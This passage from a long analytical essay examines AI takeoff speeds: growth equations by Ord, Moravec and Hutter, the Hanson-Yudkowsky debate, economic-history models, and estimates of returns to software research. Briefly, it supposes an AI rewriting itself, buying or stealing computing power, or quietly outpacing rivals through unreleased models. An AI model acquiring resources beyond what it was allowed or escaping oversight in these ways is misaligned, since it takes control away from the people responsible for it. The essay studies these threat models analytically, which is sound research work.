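The parameter *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder. At *β* = 0, they don't get harder, which is Solomonoff's original case. At *β* = 1, each doubling of *x* doubles the research needed for the next 1% gain.

Growth now runs away only if the research community grows faster than difficulty. Dividing the equation for *c* by the equation for *x* shows that, once both are large, *c* grows in proportion to *x*^((1 + *β*)/2). Each doubling of *x* therefore multiplies the research community by 2^((1 + *β*)/2) and the difficulty by 2^*β*. If *β* is below 1, the community grows by more and the growth is singular. If *β* is 1, both grow by the same factor and growth is exponential. If *β* is above 1, difficulty grows by more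 and growth is slower than exponential.

With *β* = 1 and *R* = 0.1, the doubling time for *x* starts at four years and settles at about 5.3. The number of AI researchers grows exponentially, so the share of research done by humans shrinks toward zero, but computing improves a little more slowly than it did when humans did all the research. The AI researchers still make a large difference, because a human community of constant size would produce only linear growth.

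For AI software, the same balance is measured by the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *S* is the amount of AI thinking a fixed stock of hardware can support and *E* is cumulative research effort, then *S* is proportional to *E*^*r*, and *E* is proportional to *S*^(1/*r*). If AI does all the research, the effort added each year is proportional to *S*. Total effort then grows at a percentage rate proportional to *S*/*S*^(1/*r*), and *S* grows *r* times as fast as that. The growth rate of software is therefore proportional to *S*^(1 − 1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

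| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes 12 months | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 16 days | 3.3 years |

The threshold is again 1, since *r* is 1/*β*. In Yudkowsky's series, every doubling takes the same amount of work, so *r* is infinite. A takeoff doesn't need such an extreme assumption, but an *r* slightly above 1 isn't enough for a sudden one. At 1.2, growth is singular, but a thousandfold improvement still takes more than six years if the first doubling takes one. Much therefore depends on how far *r* is from 1, and *r* is hard to estimate.

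### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's paper questions whether growth above this threshold would be singular at all. He starts from the equation that most recent models share:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

*A* is some measure of AI's ability or efficiency, *k* is a constant and *p* determines the shape of the growth. (Ord calls this exponent *r*, but it is not the *r* used above. In terms of that earlier *r*, it equals 2 − 1/*r*.) Growth is exponential at *p* = 1, and at any higher value *A* reaches infinity in a finite time.

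Economists derive such an equation from three effects. As AI becomes more efficient, the same hardware can run more AI researchers. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^*λ*, with *λ* no greater than 1. Ideas also get harder to find, at the rate *β*. The exponent *p* is then 1 + *λ* − *β*, and growth is singular if *λ* is greater than *β*. Solomonoff doubted that duplication would matter much inside a large machine. He expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to be far more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew instead of having to explain it to one another as human colleagues do.

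Ord notes that *A* in these models usually measures how many AI researchers a given amount of hardware can run. The models therefore describe an explosion of labour, in which the researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He treats the models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

In this family of equations, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. If *A* grows at the speed *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes the time d*A*/*f*(*A*), and adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives either a finite or an infinite total. The total is finite if *f*(*A*) is *A*², or even *A* to the power 1.001. It is infinite if *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, although this growth is also faster than exponential. The logarithm of *A* then grows exponentially, and *A*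 is finite at every date. If *A* starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every year, *A* is 4 after one year, 65,536 after four and 4.3 billion after five.

Moravec had found the same gap in equations for Vinge's idea. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he let computers produce knowledge at a rate that rose with their speed, then weakened the link between knowledge and speed to see when the singularity would disappear. The equations still gave a singularity when speed grew as the square of knowledge, but not when it was proportional to knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) added a case in between. If *x* grows at a rate of *x*(1 + log *x*), growth is very fast but there is no singularity, whereas squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back.

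Growth of this kind could happen if each researcher benefits a little from having more colleagues. If each of *A* researchers contributes in proportion to log *A*, their total contribution is proportional to *A* log *A*. Sandberg recounts that Kurzweil argued for this form and compared it to the internet, whose value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Ord finds the idea plausible but says the range of such equations would be little more than a footnote by itself. He admits that the range is narrow, and even slight duplication or difficulty would push growth out of it.

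### The time around the loop

The range becomes much wider once the model allows for the time improvement takes. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design a better system, train or build it, and then put it to work. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time.

If every trip around the self-improvement loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can't reach infinity in finite time. Only a finite number of trips fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, however large. If *A* grows continuously at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *A*², it reaches infinity in finite time, but if it grows by *A*² once per fixed-length generation, it grows only doubly exponentially.

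Ord proves that growth in steps is singular, meaning that ability goes to infinity in a finite time, only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and ability must rise without an upper bound. Times that halve with each generation shrink quickly enough, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't. The size of each gain hardly matters, and larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

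He illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years (the unit is arbitrary) and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, but there is no singularity. The second loop does have a singularity, although its *n*th trip takes only slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 years, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

The numbers make the result look less reassuring than it sounds. Starting from 1, the non-singular loop takes *A* to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number 620 digits long, all in just over two years. The singular loop needs about 40 years to add 50 to *A*, and reaches infinity after about a century. Ord's theorem is about whether growth ever reaches infinity, and a process that never does can still grow faster than one that does on every timescale people care about.

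Ord's result matters more when each trip around the loop adds a limited amount. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model improves, which currently takes months of training. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly ranks software as the fastest loop and chip production as the slowest, because making more chips requires new factories.

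If the generation time stops falling and each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential again. Ord therefore sketches an explosion in phases, starting with the exponential growth that human researchers already produce. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once they can't get any shorter, growth continues at a high but constant percentage rate until ability levels off near some ceiling. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, gives related reasons to doubt that acceleration will last. A larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and checking each new system may take more resources.

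If AI made research ten times faster but no faster after that, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. Ord says even this would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

It would also be hard to know which phase had begun. Suppose an AI measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure will be about 310 times its original size after a year but will never reach infinity, even though its early growth looks like the start of a singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) aims to separate the two kinds of growth with tests on power use, data bandwidth and benchmark scores. Ord's analysis limits what such tests can establish, because growth over any finite period is compatible with both outcomes unless we already know the form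 of the equation. He suggests also tracking generation times, and perhaps requiring AI companies to report them.

### Where the halving series depends on this

Yudkowsky's series depends on each doubling of computing speed halving the time to the next. Moore's law gives a doubling every two years of calendar time, and the argument treats those as two years of thinking. But engineers also wait for factories, measurements and test chips, which don't speed up when the engineers think faster.

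Suppose that 18 of the 24 months are spent on thinking and six on manufacturing that can't be sped up. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5, 8.25 and 7.1 months, approaching a limit of six. Progress levels off at four times its original speed and doesn't run away. The human engineers are still just as obsolete as in the original series, and computing eventually improves fourfold a year.

The conclusion changes if fast thinkers can use the waiting time. Suppose each generation of chips takes two years, and the engineers build in every improvement they have thought of by then. In the first generation they find one doubling. Thinking twice as fast, they find two more in the second, which makes them eight times as fast as at the start. In the third they find eight more, so after six years they are 2,048 times as fast. These numbers come from Ord's non-singular loop, and the growth they describe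 does not settle toward a steady rate. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite speed in a finite time, but it keeps growth manageable only if something also limits the gain per generation. That limit could come from the harder problems Hanson describes, or from the need to test one idea on real hardware before working on the next.

### Speed, intelligence and physical limits

Even if speed ran away, intelligence might not. Much as Vinge separated faster minds from better ones, Hutter separates a speed explosion, a rapid rise in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. He imagines a virtual society whose inhabitants and surroundings all run faster and faster. The inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. If they alone sped up, they would have more time to think about each thing they observed and should make better decisions, but there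 may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. Spending the extra computing power on more inhabitants wouldn't make any of them smarter. The group might become smarter, though Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. He also thinks an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is implausible, even with better algorithms.

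Humans outside such a society could lose their influence in either case. Hutter expects them to play a shrinking part in building the computers and soon to be unable to follow what is going on, because they are too slow and less intelligent.

Intelligence may also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and extra speed can't improve on it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although finding it would take far more computing power than anyone has. Hutter uses chess to show how a change of scale can create an infinity. If a program's intelligence, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to a maximum of 1, the same progress measured as 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity. Ord gives a practical example. When a system's success rate reaches 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite, though it has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Hutter doubts that humans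 are anywhere near the maximum in the real world, but he can't rule it out.

Progress could stop well below the best possible mind. Ord lists several possible limits: the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best neural network may use its computing power poorly, and some skills may require data that nobody has collected.

The limits set by physics are very distant. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth in its resources must eventually end. Sandberg also cites a bound on information, which is roughly 10^43 bits for a one-kilogram system about a metre across. A kilogram of today's densest storage drives holds around 10^16 bits, which leaves room for about 90 more doublings. Hutter argues similarly that physics probably forbids a true singularity, but that today's computers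 are so far from the physical limits on computing power that reaching them would still transform the world.

The halving series would fail much sooner than that, because each doubling also requires building physical hardware. By the twenty-seventh doubling, engineers would have less than a second to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers.

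## Would one project leap ahead, or would the whole world speed up?

A takeoff could happen inside one project or across the whole world. If a single AI project doubled its abilities every month while everyone else carried on as before, it would soon be stronger than all of them together. If the whole economy doubled every month, life would change just as quickly, but each company and country would still have rivals about as capable as itself.

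Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these two possibilities in blog posts in late 2008, which fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.) Both accepted that machines could bring much faster growth, but they disagreed about how much of it one project could keep to itself.

### A mind that rewrites itself, or an economy of parts

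Yudkowsky still pictured a single AI rewriting itself, like his "seed" AI of 1998. He argued that humans have used their discoveries to improve farms, schools, laboratories and computers, but never their own brains, while an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own mind. Rivals couldn't simply buy these improvements, because a change designed for one AI might not work in another with a different design. By the time they developed their own, the leader would be too far ahead to catch.

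Hanson pictured useful ability as a large collection of small parts that people trade and copy. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, uses the example of a tractor, which has thousands of parts. Even a spectacular improvement in one part makes the whole tractor only a little better. Most gains come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. On this view, a project that cut itself off from everyone else's improvements would fall behind, even if its own were very clever.

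Hanson tested Yudkowsky's idea with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and uses each generation of tools to build the next. It plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries at once. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of the first animal or human brains, and that even farming was too small a change to compare.

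Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. The lead grows when competitors start with very different resources, when winning one round helps to win the next, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need one another's products. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on earth, but farming and industry spread more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily.

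Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. One of his additions was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than scientists do.

### Engelbart's tools and human brains

Hanson's main real example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing in a single demonstration. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools hadn't made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because building a good tool also takes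 thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He compared a weak loop to earning $100,000 a year, buying one bond that pays $500 a year, and spending the interest. Income rises once, by half a percent, and stays there. If someone instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, the holding would grow 4% a year and double about every 18 years. The engineers in his halving series have a much stronger loop, because they run on the chips they design. Chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster.

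Hanson objected that "recursion" could mean two things. If it means that several factors encourage one another in a loop, some such loops don't accelerate. If it means accelerating growth, which AI systems would have it is still an open question. This seems right, and Yudkowsky himself said that most AIs wouldn't take off. Engelbart's career suggests that a brilliant team with better tools doesn't pull far ahead of the rest of the world. But it is weak evidence about AI in either direction, because his tools never did the inventing, as tools that replaced the team would.

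Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a sceptic guesses that the new human brains might design things 50% faster than natural selection. At that rate they would need another eight billion years to take the lead, and the sun would swell up before then. The sceptic wrongly judges a new process by the speed of the old one. Yudkowsky also adapted Vinge's point about dogs, saying that a chimpanzee couldn't do in a century what a human does in 95 years.

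Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the step from chimpanzees to humans can't happen twice. Humans have symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations, and in an important sense chimpanzees have neither. Gaining these for the first time is a different kind of change from improving them. If Vinding is right, the example fits Hanson's model rather well, since humans got ahead by copying useful ideas from one another.

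Another difficulty is that evolution never selected for skill at science or engineering, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Chimpanzees were bad at both partly for that reason, so a small change in the brain could bring a large jump in ability. AI developers constantly work to improve useful abilities, so there should be fewer large jumps left to make.

The human lead also took a very long time to show. Hanson estimated that our ancestors' population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years of hunting and gathering. Other apes had no way to copy the human brain, but an AI company can hire its rival's engineers, read their papers or steal their code. Human evolution is therefore a good model for an AI takeoff only if rivals find AI improvements nearly as hard to copy as brains.

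### What long-run growth suggests

Hanson expected a shared takeoff and estimated its speed from economic history. He divided the past into eras in which the economy (or, before farming, the population) doubled at a roughly steady rate.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
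| Next era, if the jump is similar | about 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times |

The last row divides 15 years by 250 and by 60. Hanson's own range, a week to a month, is shorter than these round numbers give and closer to the results of his earlier paper. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted three exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years and found an underlying industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. If the next jump matched an earlier one, output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

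That precision is misleading, because a sum of four exponentials fit the data almost as well as Hanson's preferred model (an average error of 1.8% versus 1.7%) and gave possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years. There are also only two or three past jumps to generalise from. When Hanson refitted the models using data up to 1900, the four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. The abstract of another version of the paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time of days.

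Hanson's new era would need only machines that could do most mental work, even if they were no cleverer than people. He thought software copies of human brains were the most likely route. Raising and training a human worker takes about two decades, while a factory could make machine workers as fast as buyers wanted them. Their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would spend more on better computers.

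Such fast growth would make small leads matter much more. Suppose rivals copy everything a leading company does, but six months late. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 8,000 times. So in Hanson's takeoff, the world would speed up together only if copying sped up too.

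David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, replaced the separate eras with one accelerating curve, fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55. Each doubling of output makes growth about 46% faster, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Roodman added random shocks, so a plague could delay the process or a lucky invention could speed it up. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way.

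The acceleration comes from ideas, which everyone can use at once. If workers, factories and skills all double, output doubles. If technology doubles too, output quadruples, leaving four times as much to reinvest. Roodman takes the result of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast. He thinks it could shoot upwards, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if it used up something essential.

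The ancient data are a serious weakness in the claim that growth has sped up with the size of the economy ever since farming began. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traced one influential set of estimates, for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE, to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth did accelerate around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. Christiano replied that bad data should make us less certain, not more confident in separate eras. He also objected that a model with several eras has more numbers to adjust, and he thought it fitted the better data since 1500 very poorly.

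In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes. His own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 5% chance of output as high as 1820's. But he noted that episodes needn't rule out a singularity. If Hanson's next era doubled output in days, another might soon follow and double it in seconds.

Recent growth also fits Roodman's curve poorly. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer. Output since 1990 has repeatedly been lower than Roodman's model would have predicted.

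Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for why growth accelerated for so long and then steadied. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began having fewer children, and the loop broke. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas get harder to find, it takes a growing population just to keep growth constant, so steady growth since 1880 is unsurprising. AI could restore the loop if extra output bought more machine researchers. This is a better reason to expect acceleration than the historical growth curve, because it doesn't depend on guesses about output in 5000 BCE.

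### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky thought comparisons with past growth were the wrong method, because nobody in those eras could use new technology to build a better brain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he instead proposed studying "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to get faster hardware or better algorithms.

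He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi raised *k* to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

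Yudkowsky described three cases for AI. With *k* well below 1, self-improvement soon stalls. If improvement grows only as the logarithm of the work, a million units of work yield about 14 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 14 adds almost nothing. With *k* slightly above 1, AI raises growth gradually, and no single system outweighs the billions of people and machines in the rest of the economy. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. With *k* well above 1 and a short loop, an AI quickly rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computing power, without waiting for new factories.

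His evidence for the third case was that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This comparison, which he called "incredibly oversimplified", suggests that better brains didn't become drastically harder to find, but engineers may face different difficulties than evolution did. Fermi could predict when his reactor would run because he already understood uranium, but nobody understood AI that well.

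Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same problem as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Some of it comes from people and machines outside the system, and some from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes.

Suppose outsiders supply 100 units of effort a year, the system supplies a number of units equal to its ability, and each extra point of ability takes 2 units. At ability 10, the total effort is 110 units, so ability rises at 55 points a year. At 100, the system contributes as much as the outsiders, a stage Bostrom calls the crossover, and ability rises at 100 points a year. At 1,000, it rises at 550 points a year. Going from 10 to 100 takes about 1.2 years, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes about 3.4. If recalcitrance,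 the effort needed for each extra point, instead rose in proportion to ability after the crossover, the second stage would take nearly 15 years.

By these numbers, one project could break away once its own system does most of the work. At ability 10, outsiders still do 91% of it. If they publish their work, the leader's rivals benefit too, and the leader's advantage comes only from the other 9%. Hanson's model fits this early stage. At ability 1,000, the system does 91% of the work and its owners can keep the results secret, so Yudkowsky's model could fit.

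Bostrom also compared the length of takeoff with the usual gap between competitors, which he put at a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. A takeoff lasting decades would give rivals time to catch up, but one lasting weeks would probably be over before the second project began its own.

### A slightly worse version first

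Christiano argues for a slow takeoff on the grounds that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Someone will therefore build a merely very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, and the first will already change the world a great deal. By the time the incredibly powerful AI arrives, the economy will be growing fast and many others will have capable AI.

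Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than world output has ever grown. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

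The test's result can depend on quite small differences in AI's growth rate. Suppose AI produces 1% as much as the rest of the economy, which grows by 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, world output will have grown 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If AI's output quadruples every year, world output will have grown only 1.7-fold in the four years before that doubling, so the takeoff is fast. AI's output grows smoothly in both cases, so a "fast" result needn't mean that anyone made a sudden breakthrough.

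Yudkowsky replied that a dangerous AI might hardly affect output before it was too late. He expected growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. A less extreme version of this reply is more persuasive. Businesses take years to adopt new technology, and a company might use its best AI for research instead of selling it. An AI that was excellent at breaking into computers or designing weapons could give its owner great power while adding almost nothing to measured output. If AI went from useful to superhuman in two years, a four-year doubling of output could not happen in between.

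Christiano thinks economic output is a good guide to other large effects, including military advantage. This is plausible if companies compete to sell their best systems, because customers would then turn new abilities into output fairly quickly, but much less plausible if companies keep those systems for internal use.

### How often technology jumps

Christiano's argument is stronger if most technologies improve in small steps. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for exceptions. It asked people on Facebook, on Quora and in conversation for examples, and collected around ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019). According to Discover, it offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical cases.

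AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured each jump in technological progress by the number of years it would have taken at the previous rate. If a measure had been rising by two points a year and one invention added 300, for example, the jump would be worth 150 years. By an April 2020 update (Grace, 2020), the study had covered 37 technological trends and found ten clear jumps of more than a century and another five of between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons were among the largest, at about 6,000 years. The study also lists 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

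Ten of the 37 trends had large jumps, but people suggested these trends because they already looked sudden, so the rate among randomly chosen trends would probably be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds apparently big jumps in 12 of a separate list of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would hold up under closer study, which would leave about 4 in 50 technologies with a large and clear jump. The author suspects that even this is too high.

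AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large jumps are rare and that the arguments for expecting one with AGI are unconvincing, though not decisively so. This gives Christiano's view some support, but the rare exceptions include the atomic bomb, which gave one country a four-year monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon. And if progress is gradual but steep, even a short lead may be enough for one project to leap ahead.

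### What language models have favoured

Language models have mostly spread as Hanson's model would suggest, with the leaks, shared standards and mutual dependence on his list. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of these models, and other companies soon adopted it. Later models improved through more computing power, more data and many refinements in training. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model that anyone could download. Competing developers also train similar designs on chips from the same few suppliers.

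He was less successful at predicting how people would build capable AI. In 2008 he thought copying the brain was the best chance of human-level machines within a century. Hanson argued in a later book, quoted by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, that the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research. The transformer is evidence against that, although much of its success came from how much computing power developers could use with it. One general method has produced systems that can write, translate, program and prove theorems, which is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of general intelligence than to a market in specialised parts.

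But Yudkowsky's model doesn't describe the route there very well. No small project surprised the world with a program that had rewritten itself. The leading models needed huge data centres and large staffs, and they learned from text written by millions of people. Progress has been gradual, but the expense limits how many companies can compete at the front, so it has become concentrated in a few firms. World output hasn't come close to a four-year doubling.

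Most of this experience comes from before Bostrom's crossover, when people still did most of the work of improving AI. It therefore supports Hanson and Christiano much more on the approach to human-level AI than on what happens afterwards. Shared progress is also easiest to see, because companies publish results for the models they sell. The leading companies have stronger models they haven't released, and the best downloadable models are some months behind even the best models on sale.

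So far, a lead of a few months has mattered fairly little, because a rival could soon do nearly everything the leader could. It would matter far more if unreleased models did most of a company's research and their abilities doubled every month. The company could then pass the crossover while its public products still looked like everyone else's.

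## Could better software alone produce rapid takeoff?

A company could pull ahead this quickly only if it didn't have to wait for new chips, because chip factories take years to build. It can install better algorithms on the chips it already owns. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms alone keep AI progress accelerating while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe a feedback loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI systems do the research on AI software, which includes model designs, training methods and data, and the tools that let models act on their own. When these systems find an improvement, the same chips can run more AI researchers or train better ones. This stronger workforce then finds the next improvement without needing new hardware.

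The feedback loop is complete at full automation, which Eth and Davidson define as AI that could replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, GovAI counts only thousands of people working on the most advanced AI.

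The first AI copies might be very inefficient researchers. If AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect AI to need less thinking time soon after full automation. As a rough guess, software efficiency would then double every month or two, instead of about every six months.

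Whether progress keeps speeding up after that initial jump depends on whether *r*, the returns to software research, is above 1.

### Ideas get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) uses evidence from other fields to support Hanson's point that improvements get harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because the industry added far more money and people. AI researchers would face the same problem, and even a slow decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

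The chip example is less damaging than it looks. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. That gives an *r* of about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar values, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, all far above 1. Chip progress didn't run away, because better chips didn't take over the work of designing chips.

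Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that good returns early in a field don't last. Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what any fixed set of chips can do, but they doubt that the limit lies just above human ability. Humans are presumably only the first species clever enough to do science, and AI training probably uses far more computation than a human brain does before adulthood, which suggests that software has a lot of room to improve. Some further progress is therefore likely, but we can't infer from this how many doublings are left.

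Eth and Davidson estimate *r* for software by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which puts *r* at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They then allow up to a twofold increase for gains made after the main training run, and perhaps another for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4.

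They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. These adjustments are informed guesses, and they are large enough to determine whether *r* is above or below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold improvement takes just over three months at *r* = 2 but 85 years at *r* = 0.5. Even at 0.5, though, efficiency would rise about 13-fold in the first year before progress became very slow.

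### New estimates in 2026

Most estimates of *r* assume that enough mediocre AI researchers can equal a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore calculates two kinds of returns, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion.

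Efficiency returns measure how quickly the amount of AI labour supplied by the same chips grows. Capability returns measure how quickly AI takes over tasks that previously only humans could do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, while improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour across more tasks, leaving less for each.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency returns at only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

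The biggest unknown is how fast software efficiency is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that it multiplies by between 1.5 and 10 each year. If research staff grows about 2.4 times a year, as Tadepalli assumes, these estimates imply values of *r* from about 0.5 to 2.7. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds estimates of *r* above and below 1 in three fields of AI, and warns that the measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

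The table uses central estimates from Tadepalli's comparison of published work. The last column shows how long a thousandfold improvement would take at each value if the first doubling took a month.

| Basis of the estimate | *r* | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 months |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 months |
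| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3 months |

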